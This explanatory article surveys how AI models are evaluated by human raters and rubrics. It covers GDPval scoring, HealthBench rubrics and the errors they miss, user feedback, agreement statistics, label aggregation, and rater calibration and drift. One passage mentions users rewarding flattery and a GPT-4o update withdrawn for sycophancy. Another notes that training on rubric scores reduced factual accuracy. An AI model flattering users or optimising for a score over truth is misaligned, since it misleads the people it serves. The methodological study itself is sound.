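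Layout may also have biased the experts. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) notes that Claude Opus 4.1 won 14% of comparisons on plain-text tasks but 46% on PDFs, and suggests that graders favored neat formatting even when the content was no better. But Patwardhan and colleagues point out that plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, which could also explain the gap. To separate the effect of layout from that of content, OpenAI would need to show experts the same content in neat and plain versions. Even then, not every effect of layout would be a bias, since a messy slide deck is worse work. The experts may also have guessed which model they were judging, because Grok's responses sometimes identified it by name.

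Models have improved quickly on GDPval. Claude Opus 4.1, the best model in the original study, matched or beat the professional in 47.6% of comparisons. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* reports 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4, and OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports 84.9% for GPT-5.5.

These figures count ties as successes, so a score of 50% doesn't mean a model is as good as the professionals. If 20% of comparisons were ties, an equally good model would win 40%, lose 40% and score 60%. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, shows the share of outright wins by default, and on that measure the same model would score 40%.

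OpenAI now also uses GDPval v2, an internal successor to GDPval with longer assignments. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on GDPval v2 than its predecessor did.

### HealthBench: grading against a list

HealthBench tests medical advice with rubrics. It has 5,000 conversations, which OpenAI produced partly with models and partly by having people try to trip models up. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians, who wrote criteria specific to each conversation. There are 48,562 different criteria in total, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. Each is worth between −10 and +10 points. A model, originally GPT-4.1, decides whether an answer meets each one, and the score for the answer is:

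score = points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total positive points available

Suppose the psychiatrist's rubric from the first section, which is worth 10 points, also deducted 5 for telling the patient to double the next dose. An answer that gave this advice but otherwise earned 7 points would score (7 − 5)/10, or 0.2.

To test the grader, OpenAI had physicians judge whether answers met 34 widely used criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that two physicians judged each criterion for most answers, and that they disagreed in 22.5% of cases. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* compares graders using balanced F1, a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to recognising met and unmet criteria. Against the physicians' judgements, GPT-4.1 scored 0.71, the average physician 0.65 and the newer model DeepSeek-V4-Pro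 0.62. GPT-4.1 therefore applies the criteria about as well as a physician does, though this comparison doesn't test whether they are the right criteria.

Borgohain and Mariathas also looked for features of the questions that divided physicians. Disagreement was more common when a criterion called for a value judgement, but together the features of wording and length they tested explained only about 1% of the variation. The length of the answer made no clear difference, though longer answers could still have swayed all the physicians in the same direction. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty had no effect. Giving raters the missing facts may therefore help more than refining the criteria, although these problems with the conversation still explained only about 3% of the variation.

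Rubrics can go wrong in several ways:

- **Vague criteria.** *ExecRubrics* (2026) gives the example "does not overstate certainty", which leaves the grader to decide what counts as overstating.
- **Bundled criteria.** If one criterion asks for both the right drug and the right dose, a grader can't record that an answer got only one of them right. In *Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), an AI judge flagged 29.6% of the criteria in HealthBench Professional, a follow-up benchmark, as bundled. It flagged 65.4% as misaligned or too rigid, though physicians might not agree with it.
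- **Too few or too many criteria.** The creators of *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, found in a pilot that short lists missed important content and long ones gave too much weight to minor details. They settled on 30 criteria per case. HealthBench averages about 11 in the sample that Farrow and colleagues studied, and HealthBench Professional about 2.
- **Arbitrary points.** *GAPS* (2025), which proposes a rival benchmark built from clinical guidelines, objects that HealthBench doesn't explain why one criterion is worth more than another.

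More precise instructions don't always draw out more information. In *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment*, Kraus and Kroll (2025) recount a project at the University of California, Los Angeles that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers defined violence so carefully that raters agreed closely, but *America's Funniest Home Videos* ended up in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*, a grouping few viewers would have chosen. Kraus and Kroll advise developers to rely on people's ordinary understanding of such concepts. In Coyne's terms, a detailed definition suits raters who extend the designers' judgement, but it hinders a developer who wants to know what the public thinks.

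### What a checklist misses

A rubric can't penalise an error that nobody thought to list. If the psychiatrist had left out the criterion about doubling the dose, the dangerous answer would have scored 0.7, the same as a safe one.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, measured how often this happens. They had a model insert a single error, such as a wrong dose or an invented study, into each of a set of answers to questions from three benchmarks, HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and LiveMedBench. Twelve clinical reviewers, including doctors and medical students, checked 117 of the altered HealthBench answers. In 80% of their reviews, they judged that the error would change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. An automated grader then scored the original and altered answers using each benchmark's rubrics.

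On all three benchmarks, the most common result was a tie. On HealthBench, the original beat the altered version only about 20 percentage points more often than it lost. On HealthBench Professional, the scores barely distinguished the two. Wrong doses and wrong numerical thresholds were among the errors that rubrics missed most often, though clinicians agreed they were serious. Rubric writers can't anticipate every wrong number an answer might contain.

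In defence of rubrics, another experiment by Farrow and colleagues suggests that a good one does catch errors in the facts it names. They compared correct and false answers to 490 medical questions, using rubrics that were mostly lists of specific facts. When the false answers were hardest to spot, only 3.6% of pairs received the same score. That rose to 39% when the researchers removed the criteria that checked facts. It is also unclear whether a grader without a list would do better, because results with generic rubrics depended heavily on which model did the grading.

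Farrow and colleagues tried two ways to fill the gaps. They first added a criterion for each type of error, which caught 91% of invented evidence and 62% of treatment errors. But they knew which errors they had inserted, and the grader also flagged real studies as invented, especially recent ones. They then had a model break each answer into claims and search for evidence on each. Among 380 pairs that the rubrics had scored equally, this caught about 78% of the inserted errors. It also flagged at least one claim in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had checked those originals, so some of these flags may have been correct.

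With a human rater, a simpler remedy is to ask what else is wrong with the answer and have the rater mark the passage. This matters most when developers train on rubric scores, because such training does nothing to discourage errors that the rubric misses. Farrow and colleagues cite earlier research in which it made answers more complete but less factually accurate.

### Feedback from ordinary users

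A chatbot's users give feedback for free, and they know better than any hired rater what they wanted. The simplest form is the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, which records a verdict on a single answer, usually without a reason, and only from people who bother to press it. These users may also reward flattery, a risk that became public when OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in 2025. ChatGPT sometimes shows two answers instead and asks the user to pick one, which gives the developer a preference label, but users have no particular reason to read both answers carefully. The developer also can't easily test users with gold items or repeated questions, because the users write the prompts.

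Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, propose generating the two answers with models of known unequal quality. Attentive users should choose the stronger model more often than those who click at random:

P(user picks the stronger model) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2)

Here μ is how often a fully attentive user would prefer the stronger model, and η is the user's attentiveness, from 0 to 1. If μ is 0.74, a fully attentive user will pick the stronger model about 37 times in 50, and a random clicker about 25 times. The developer estimates each user's attentiveness from their votes and discards the votes of the least attentive users.

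A bigger gap between the models makes careless users easier to spot but makes each vote less informative. If μ is 0.98, an attentive user will pick the stronger model 49 times in 50. But if every pair has a gap that large, each vote provides only 0.02 units of information, as measured by p(1 − p), compared with 0.19 when μ is 0.74.

Cai and Li simulated 400 users who cast 50 votes each, with a reward model supplying the attentive choices. They dropped the 20% of users who seemed least attentive and trained a model on the remaining votes. The trained model beat its untrained version 64% of the time, both when μ was 0.98 and when it was 0.74. Without filtering, it won 58% of the time at 0.98 and 60% at 0.74. Filtering made no difference when both answers came from the same model.

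The method can misclassify users with unusual taste as careless. Someone who reads every answer closely but likes the weaker model's shorter replies will look inattentive, and the developer will discard their votes. The simulation couldn't reveal this problem because its attentive users' preferences all matched the reward model. In the main version of the method, the developer must also know μ in advance and assume that it is the same for everyone. Cai and Li suggest estimating it from a few tens of comparisons that experts have labelled, and grouping users if their questions differ too much.

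Users can also help decide what counts as a good answer. For a new benchmark of everyday tasks, OpenAI had about 100 ChatGPT users write tasks they wanted done and rubrics for judging the results, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra scores higher on new everyday task benchmark*. GPT-6 Astra scored 80%, up from 49.3% for GPT-5.2. The users had to show that they knew what a good answer looked like; someone proposing a financial-planning task, for example, was expected to have worked with a financial adviser for several years. Such a small and carefully selected group can't represent all ChatGPT users.

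## Is disagreement between raters error or information?

Even when a question is well designed, two raters will sometimes answer it differently. The developer then has to decide whether one of them made a mistake or the difference of opinion is worth recording. A common first step is to measure how often raters disagree.

### Measuring agreement

Percentage agreement is the share of items that two raters label the same way. It can be high by chance. Suppose two raters each read the same 100 chatbot answers and call 80 of them harmful, and their labels match on 80 answers. If both had assigned their labels at random, they would still have agreed 68% of the time, with both saying "harmful" 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8) and both saying "harmless" 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2).

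Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters got from chance towards perfect agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Here kappa is (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68), or 0.375, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Kappa is much lower than the 80% raw agreement because the raters agreed far less often about harmless answers. Both said "harmful" for 70 answers and both said "harmless" for 10, so they agreed on only 10 of the 30 answers that at least one of them thought harmless. If each had called half the answers harmful, chance agreement would be 50%, and the same 80% raw agreement would give a kappa of 0.6. Comparing kappas between projects is therefore risky if harmful answers are much rarer in one of them.

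Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance

In the example, alpha is 0.378, almost the same as kappa. Alpha has the advantage of working with any number of raters, even if some skip items, and it can count close ratings as smaller disagreements. If a developer squares the differences on a five-point scale, a disagreement between 1 and 5 counts 16 times as much as one between 1 and 2. A weighted version of kappa does the same for two raters.

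Kappas for preference labels are usually modest. For *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev had 33 people in a graduate computer science course compare pairs of AI answers, with two raters for each pair. The two raters made the same choice (A, B or no preference) 59% of the time, and the weighted kappa was 0.40. The 72.6% agreement among InstructGPT's raters would be a kappa of about 0.45 if chance agreement were 50%.

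None of these statistics measures accuracy. Two raters who are each right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, and make their mistakes independently, agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). So do two raters who are right only 10% of the time. If 95% of answers are harmless, two raters who always click "harmless" agree on everything and miss every harmful answer. Kappa is undefined in that case, because chance agreement is also 100%.

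Raters can also overlook the same errors. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* compared overall quality scores with separate marks for ten types of error. Refusing to answer affected the overall scores most, while factual errors and inconsistencies affected them much less. Two raters who score this way could agree closely on a score that is a poor measure of whether the answer is true.

### Why raters disagree

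Raters can disagree for at least five reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Source | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Slip | A tired rater means to click A and clicks B | A second rater |
| Unclear instructions | One rater counts swearing as harmful, and the guidelines don't mention it | Better guidelines |
| Missing expertise | One rater doesn't know that a drug dose is wrong | A rater who knows |
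| Ambiguous item | "Pretend you are a postgresql server" could ask for a description or a working command prompt | More context, or a record of both readings |
| Different values | Raters disagree about whether anyone should physically discipline a pet | A record of the split, or a decision by the developer |

Kraus and Kroll call disagreement "noise" when it comes from inattention, mistakes or unclear guidelines, and "signal" when raters have to draw on their own beliefs and experiences. They would fix the first kind and keep the second. The two can be hard to tell apart. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on the subject, points out that the sources of disagreement interact. For example, people from different groups may read the same ambiguous sentence differently.

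The PostgreSQL and pet prompts come from *Diverging Preferences* (2024), in which Zhang, Wang and colleagues sorted real disagreements between raters by cause. In one dataset, MultiPref, four raters chose between each pair of answers. In the other, HelpSteer2, three to five raters scored each answer for helpfulness. Raters preferred different answers in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs, even excluding pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers looked for causes in a sample of these pairs. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100%.

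| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to several readings | 20% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
| Taste, especially in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Which of two refusals is better | 20% | 0% |
| Refusal on safety grounds | 16% | 0% |
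| Whether to comply or refuse | 5% | 4% |
| Refusal because the model says it can't do the task | 4% | 4% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from raters' individual preferences rather than their mistakes. The table is weaker evidence for this than it seems, because it has no row for raters' slips. "Errors" means errors in the AI's answer, which one rater might notice and another miss. The researchers also inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the raters. Two answers nearly always differ in length, so length would have seemed a plausible cause even if a rater had clicked the wrong button. The researchers agreed moderately with each other about the causes, with kappas of 0.59 and 0.58.

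There is a little separate evidence on whether carelessness causes disagreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* recorded how raters read the answers they compared, and found that they disagreed no more often when they had read less of the answers.

The form of the question may also create disagreement. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same people judge the same answers twice, once by scoring each answer alone and once by comparing two. Items that were simply ambiguous should have divided raters both times, but the correlation between disagreement in the two formats was only 0.2, and only about a quarter of the most divisive items in one format were also among the most divisive in the other. They conclude that disagreement depends more on the design of the task than on the item. However, nobody repeated the task in the same format, and people often contradict their own earlier answers, so some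 of the mismatch may be ordinary inconsistency.

### Combining conflicting labels

Majority vote is the simplest way to settle a disagreement, but it gives careless raters as much weight as careful ones and treats a 3–2 split like a unanimous vote.

In 1979, the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that gives more weight to reliable raters without needing an answer key. For labels of "harmful" and "harmless", it works like this:

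1. Take the majority label as a first guess at the truth for each item.
2. Compare each rater's labels with those guesses to estimate how often they call harmful items harmful, and how often they call harmless items harmful.
3. Use these rates to recalculate the probability that each item is harmful.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

Suppose the method has estimated that Ana is right 90% of the time and that Ben and Carl are each right 60% of the time. Ana calls an answer harmful, while Ben and Carl call it harmless. If harmful and harmless answers are equally common, the odds that this one is harmful are:

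(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 4

That gives Ana an 80% chance of being right, although she lost the vote. The method can also correct for a rater's habits. If Dina flags 95% of harmful answers but also 50% of harmless ones, her "harmful" label raises the probability that an answer is harmful from 50% to only 66%, while her "harmless" label lowers it to 9%.

If most raters share a misconception, the method's first guesses will contain it, and the method may then mark down the raters who were right. It also assumes every item has one true label, so it doesn't suit questions of taste.

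Developers can add the same idea to the Bradley-Terry formula by giving each rater a reliability, w:

P(rater picks A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w(rA − rB)))

A rater with w = 0 is guessing, and one with a negative w tends to choose the worse answer. If A scores one point more than B, a rater with w = 2 will pick A 88% of the time and one with w = 0.2 will pick it 55% of the time. If both raters pick B, the first rater's vote moves the score gap 16 times as far as the second's. But a low w can also mean that a careful rater has unusual taste. Attempts to screen out inattentive users have the same problem.

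The developer can also keep every rating. If three of five raters choose A, training on all five votes pulls the predicted probability that A is preferred towards 60%, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.4 between the two answers' scores, while training on the majority label alone pulls it towards 100%. Zhang and colleagues trained a reward model on HelpSteer2's combined scores, which run from 1 to 5. The average gap between the model's scores for two answers was 1.57 when raters agreed and 1.34 when they were sharply divided. A chatbot trained with such a model would learn to favour one side's preferred answer almost as strongly as if all the raters had agreed.

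Keeping every vote doesn't fully solve this, because a single score per answer can't show why two answers score nearly the same. Raters may find them equally good, or half may strongly prefer one while the rest strongly prefer the other. Zhang and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to predict a range of scores for each answer. Given one pair of answers that divided raters and one on which they agreed, this model would correctly pick out the divisive pair 16 percentage points more often than a standard reward model.

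### How many raters does each item need?

A developer with money for B ratings can have many people rate a few items or a few people rate many. Suppose the aim is to estimate what share of a model's answers people find harmful. With K different raters for each answer, the variance of the estimate is:

variance = (K × variance between answers + variance between raters of the same answer) / B

On a fixed budget, adding raters per answer makes the estimated average rating less precise, because there is money to rate fewer answers. Suppose the variance between answers is 0.05 and the variance between raters of the same answer is 0.15. Then 1,000 ratings give a standard error of 1.4 percentage points with one rater per answer and 2.5 points with ten.

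In *Don't Label Twice*, Dorner and Hardt (2024) prove a similar result for comparing two programs that sort items into two categories. Collecting one label on each of many items is a better way to find the more accurate program than taking majority votes on fewer items. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found the same pattern in real ratings, where rating each document once produced more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice.

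A single rating can't show whether an answer divides people. If people are evenly split on an answer, the estimated share on each side has a standard error of 29 percentage points with three raters, 16 with ten and 5 with a hundred.

In March 2026, two Google researchers published advice on this choice in *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026). It draws on a simulation that they and two colleagues describe in *Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025). The researchers first measured how opinions vary in real datasets, including DICES, in which 123 people rated 350 chatbot conversations for safety. The simulator then generates items and gives each its own mix of opinions, such as 60% "toxic" and 40% "not toxic". For each item, it draws K human ratings from that mix and K answers from each of two imaginary models. Model A's answers follow the same mix as people's,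 while Model B's mix is partly random noise, so A is better by design. The researchers ran the simulation 1,000 times for each combination of number of items and raters per item to see how reliably the ratings would show that A was better.

The table shows the smallest budgets that produced a statistically significant result when B's mix was 30% noise. The number in brackets is the number of raters per item that produced the strongest result at that budget.

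| Data | Matching the most common answer | Matching the full range of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 ratings (1) | 1,000 ratings (120) |
| DICES | 1,000 (1) | 500 (80) |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 (2) | 1,000 (140) |
| Tweets about jobs, five possible answers | 250 (1) | 250 (40) |
| Tweets about jobs, twelve possible answers | 500 (100) | 250 (240) |

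Korn and Welty advise developers to add items if they care only about the majority answer and to add raters if they care about the range of opinion. They say that the usual one to five raters per item is often too few, that reliable results often take more than ten, and that about 1,000 ratings in total can be enough.

A developer should not copy these numbers directly. With 120 raters per item, 1,000 ratings cover only eight comments. Eight are enough in the simulation because every item comes from the same statistical distribution, but no eight real comments could represent all the ways people insult each other. Pandita and colleagues also compared how well models matched the full range of answers, and their estimates of the difference were usually most precise with ten or fewer raters per item. They couldn't afford to test their advice on newly collected ratings.

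The simulation also treated every rating as independent, but a real rater who is strict about one comment is probably strict about the next. A follow-up by much the same team, *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), resampled real ratings to account for this. When the researchers kept together batches of toxicity ratings by the same people, comparing models on the majority answer required 2,500 ratings instead of 500. For one measure of the full range of answers, the number required rose from 500 to 1,000, and the best number of raters per item rose from 9 to 20.

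These studies are about testing models, and the best balance for training may be different. In *Judging with Confidence*, Li, Li and colleagues (2025) trained AI judges to predict what share of people would prefer each answer. One label on each of 50,000 prompts worked better than ten labels on each of 5,000. But the labels came from a model playing different characters, and the researchers used a different training method for each set.

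A developer could also save money by varying the number of raters. *Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (2026) suggests using more raters for items that seem likely to divide people and fewer for clear ones. Its models predicted disagreement moderately well from the items alone, but they often underestimated it when raters held opposing views. This method could therefore assign too few raters to some of the most divisive items.

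### Quality control or erasure?

Developers who treat consensus as quality control have a good argument. Suppose everyone prefers answer A to answer B, but 20% of raters click at random. About 10% of the ratings will favor B, and a developer who keeps the full distribution will record a minority that doesn't exist. Some raters may also exaggerate their scores to pull the average their way. The public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs on which raters strongly disagreed.

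Filtering out disagreements raises measured agreement even if the remaining labels are wrong. When Dsouza and Kovatchev removed the pairs with the largest disagreements, about an eighth of the total, weighted kappa for raters' comparisons rose from 0.43 to 0.72.

*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Kapania and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on data labelling. It argues against consensus and says that statistical methods mistake cultural differences for random error. Suppose two raters in a group of ten recognise a slur against their own community and the other eight don't. A majority vote will label the message harmless. If this happens often, the Dawid-Skene method will also estimate that the two raters flag too much, and will give less weight to their warnings about other messages.

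Munir and colleagues cite a study of tweets from vulnerable communities in Chicago, in which community members flagged more posts as aggressive than student raters did. They also say that pay can create artificial agreement. Raters often report that clients reject their work if they don't give the expected answer, so they learn to give the client's view instead of their own. The review is qualitative and can't show how much agreement comes from this pressure, but it gives developers another reason not to treat high agreement as proof of quality.

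The two sides disagree less about questions that have a right answer. A developer can use those questions as gold items to identify careful raters, then keep those raters' disagreements about everything else. Some teams also have raters discuss their differences, which can reveal a misunderstanding but may pressure a minority to give in.

### Do different groups judge safety differently?

For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025), Ali, Zhao and colleagues had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate answers to prompts about gender. The answers came from a model without safety filters. Each person rated five answers on five qualities, using a five-point scale. After accounting for the other characteristics they had recorded, the researchers found several differences between groups:

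- Men rated answers 18% less toxic and 21% less stereotypically biased than women did.
- Conservatives rated answers about 27% more emotionally aware than liberals did.
- Black participants rated answers 44% more emotionally aware and 58% more sensitive than White participants did.
- People aged 51 to 60 rated answers 41% less helpful than the youngest group did.

These percentages come from a regression for ordered ratings, so they most likely describe differences in the odds of giving a higher rating, not differences in points. If 50% of White participants gave an answer at least 4 out of 5 for emotional awareness, 44% higher odds would mean that 59% of Black participants did. If 50% of women rated an answer at least 4 for toxicity, about 45% of men would.

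A rater's group is therefore a weak predictor of how they will rate a particular answer. Members of the same group also disagreed a great deal. Krippendorff's alpha for toxicity was 0.38 among women, 0.38 among men, and between 0.33 and 0.44 in the political and ethnic groups. A developer who hires one woman can't treat her ratings as representative of women.

Ali and colleagues then trained models on different groups' ratings and found that how the ratings were collected and combined seemed to matter more than who gave them. Models trained on ratings from women, liberals or White participants improved by 3 to 5 percentage points more than models trained on ratings from men, conservatives or Black participants. Keeping all the ratings reduced toxicity by about 53% more than majority voting did, and a five-point scale reduced it by about 22% more than a yes-or-no scale.

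The first result is in percentage points and the others are relative, so the difference between them is smaller than it looks. If majority voting cut toxicity by 6 points, a 53% larger cut would add only about 3 points. The version that kept disagreement could also use all 5,475 toxicity ratings, whereas majority voting left at most one label for each of 1,761 answers, so some of the gain may have come from having more training data.

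A developer's choice of raters also interacts with how it combines their labels. If a group makes up 10% of the raters and each item goes to three people at random, 73% of items will have no rater from that group, and its members will form a majority on fewer than 3%. Recruiting a diverse workforce therefore gives a small group little influence on the final labels if the developer assigns only a few raters to each item and keeps only the majority label.

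## What does calibrating raters achieve?

Once a developer has decided which disagreements between raters to keep, it can try to reduce the rest by calibrating the raters. "Calibration" has two meanings. A calibration session teaches raters to apply the same standard, so that an answer one rater scores 4 out of 5 gets about a 4 from the others. Confidence calibration is how closely a rater's stated confidence matches how often they are right. A rater can have excellent confidence calibration and still score much more harshly than their colleagues.

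### Inside a calibration session

Badawi, Olatosi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding and Measuring COGNITIVE ATROPHY in LLM Behaviour*, trained seven psychology graduate students to judge whether chatbots encourage distressed users to lean on them instead of coping for themselves. Three clinical experts wrote the rubric and agreed on the correct scores for a set of chatbot replies. The session had four steps:

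1. Each student scored the same replies alone, giving about 400 scores.
2. The researchers compared the students' scores with the experts'.
3. The students discussed their disagreements at a workshop.
4. Each student scored a new set of replies alone, and the researchers measured the change.

Much of the discussion in such workshops is about cases that the instructions didn't cover. For *DementiaBank-Emotion* (Jeong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), raters labelled the emotions of people with Alzheimer's disease as they described a picture of children stealing cookies. Words such as "robbing" led some raters to hear emotion in a flat voice. The group decided that tone should count more than words, and the researchers added this to the guidelines. The researchers also separated happy laughter from helpless laughter, which raters then labelled as sadness.

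Some teams calibrate their raters without rewriting the instructions. In *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026), three raters and a moderator discussed their disagreements about five recordings and agreed on how to interpret the rubric, but they kept its wording and took only informal notes. Anyone who joined later would have had to learn those interpretations from colleagues. The two raters in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) instead wrote a new version of the guideline and relabelled all 120 items. They had fixed this procedure in advance and kept the original labels, so others can see what the meeting changed.

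### Effects on agreement and accuracy

After the workshop, six of the seven students in Badawi and colleagues' study matched the experts more often, by 0.8 to 7.8 percentage points. The seventh got slightly worse, and the researchers dropped that student from the panel. They report an average gain of 4.6 points for the six who stayed, but the average for all seven is 3.8. The study had no untrained comparison group, and the second set of replies may have been easier. Chance could also move one student's result by about 3 points, even if the 400 scores were independent. Writing the manual, training the students and running the workshops cost $4,000 of the $10,528 the project spent on human work.

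The two raters in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* agreed on 78 items (65%) before their calibration meeting and 89 (74%) after it. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was still only 0.31 after the meeting. Both raters answered "yes" at least 69% of the time, so they would have agreed on about 63% of items by chance. They may also have remembered some items from the first round.

Jeong and colleagues saw a larger change. Kappa rose from 0.09 before the workshop to 0.31 in the next batch, then fell to 0.23 in the batch after that. But the panel changed between batches, from nursing specialists to a mostly technical team, so neither change can be attributed to the workshop alone. On recordings of healthy people, raters who had no separate workshop reached 0.25 after the researchers excluded one rater.

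Other fields have tested rater training against comparison groups and found mixed results. In medicine, the review *Examiner training and calibration for simulated clinical examinations* describes a 2014 study in which 21 physicians scored videos of 242 students examining patients. Some of the physicians had attended a 90-minute workshop four days earlier, where they scored four videos and discussed them. These physicians scored more strictly than the untrained ones but no more accurately, measured against an expert panel's scores.

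Another medical review, *Rater Training in Medical Education*, describes two small studies of surgeons. A training video didn't make eight surgeons more consistent when they assessed knot-tying. In the other, 44 surgeons took either a longer or a shorter course. Those who took the longer course were 88% accurate, compared with 80% for the shorter one, a difference that could have been due to chance.

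*Effects of online frame-of-reference training on assessment accuracy* tested a method for training raters of physical therapy exams. It teaches them a shared picture of each level of performance, partly by giving them the correct answers to practice questions. The trained group's accuracy improved more than the control group's. *Does effectiveness in performance appraisal improve with rater training?* reports a meta-analysis which found that training people to observe behaviour closely improved the accuracy of their workplace appraisals by 0.77 standard deviations, though a separate study was inconclusive.

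The largest improvement comes from a before-and-after study of assessments of junior doctors' teaching, *Development and validity evidence for the resident-led large group teaching assessment instrument*. Reliability between raters rose from 0.04 to 0.64, where 1 is perfect. These raters began with almost no common standard, so they had a lot of room to improve. Written standards alone may not be enough. *Does Benchmarking of Rating Scales Improve Ratings of Search Performance*, a study of search-dog handlers, concludes that some handlers needed discussion and examples as well as a list of benchmarks.

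### How standards drift

Raters who agree at first may agree less over time. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) followed three students who labelled the sentiment of about 3,500 tweets in Setswana, a southern African language. The students had completed two rounds of training and discussion. Their agreement, measured by kappa, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh.

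The students sped up mostly before agreement fell, which makes haste a less likely explanation. But two of them began to give longer runs of the same label, which may mean they were paying less attention. The best predictor of agreement was how close together in time the three had labelled a tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets they all labelled within a minute and 0.65 for those they labelled more than a day apart. The later batches took longer and overlapped with coursework deadlines, so the delay may only reflect other pressures on the students. Agreement as high as 0.98 might also mean that they sometimes sat together and compared answers, though they were supposed to work independently.

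Raters can tire within a single session. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) describes a rater, chosen as an extreme case, who sorted 200 images, made almost no mistakes on the first 120 and then got sharply worse. Changes are often subtler. In *Improving Annotation Quality*, Beck (2025) found that raters became slightly less likely to call statements hateful or offensive as they worked through a task.

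A rater's standards can also change from one day to another. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two people marked annoying uses of antithesis in research papers. One of them found 5.6% of the examples from 2026 annoying in the first batch and 10.0% in the second, labelled on a different day. The rate was flat within each batch. Because the items came in random order, the change between batches affected the overall rate more than comparisons between groups of papers.

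Practice doesn't necessarily make raters agree more. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people labelled social influence techniques, such as ways of persuading someone, on two occasions. They were faster the second time, but their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, barely rose, from 0.319 to 0.327.

A change of raters can look like drift in their standards. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), agreement fell to 39% in a round when a new rater joined. The new rater agreed very little with the two returning raters, which suggests that the returning raters' standards had not suddenly changed.

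Drift in raters' standards matters most when a developer is tracking small improvements. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) analysed people's scores for an AI agent over several fortnights. Differences between fortnights explained 1.4% of the variation in scores, and fortnight and rater identity together explained 16.2%. Raters differed most on matters of degree, such as how long a pause is too long, and hardly at all on events, such as whether the video froze. If everyone's standards had shifted together, nobody could have told from the scores alone whether the agent or the raters had changed.

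Better models could cause this kind of shared shift. Suppose raters gave a good summary 5 out of 5 two years ago, but have since seen so many better ones that they would now give it 4. A new model that averages 4.5 may then be better than an old one that averaged 4.8.

As simple precautions, Kraus and Kroll recommend practice rounds and short tasks, or splitting long tasks into small chunks. Developers can also give each rater the items in a different random order, as the voice-assistant project did, so that the raters don't all reach the same item when they are tired. Random ordering also helps if a rater's severity depends on the quality of the previous item. The statistical model in *Dynamic Extended Generalized Many-Facet Rasch Model* (2026) can estimate this effect for each rater.

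### Anchor items

An anchor item is an example with an agreed score that raters use as a reference. Anchors are openly labelled, unlike hidden gold items. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) describes their use in essay marking, where a committee picks real student essays at various score points, including different approaches to the same question, and scorers rely heavily on them. A scorer who is unsure whether an essay deserves a 3 or a 4 can compare it with examples of both.

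Anchors can also reveal drift if raters periodically score them again before seeing the agreed scores. *Who Drifted* (2026) sets out the logic for automated judges. The anchors and their original human labels never change, so a change in the judge's scores for them must come from the judge. The same reasoning helps a developer interpret human scores:

| What happens | Likely cause | What to do |
|---|---|---|
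| One rater's anchor scores change | That rater has drifted | Retrain the rater |
| Everyone's anchor scores move the same way | The team's standard has shifted | Hold another session, or adopt the new standard and rescore old outputs |
| Anchor scores are stable, but raters disagree more about new outputs | The rubric doesn't cover something new | Revise the rubric and add anchors |
| Anchor scores are stable, but new outputs score higher | The model has probably improved | Keep the rubric while it still separates good outputs from better ones |

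For example, a rubric written for chatbots that never cited sources may not cover a good answer with a broken citation. Raters could score every old anchor perfectly and still disagree about the new answer, and retraining them on the old rubric would not resolve the disagreement.

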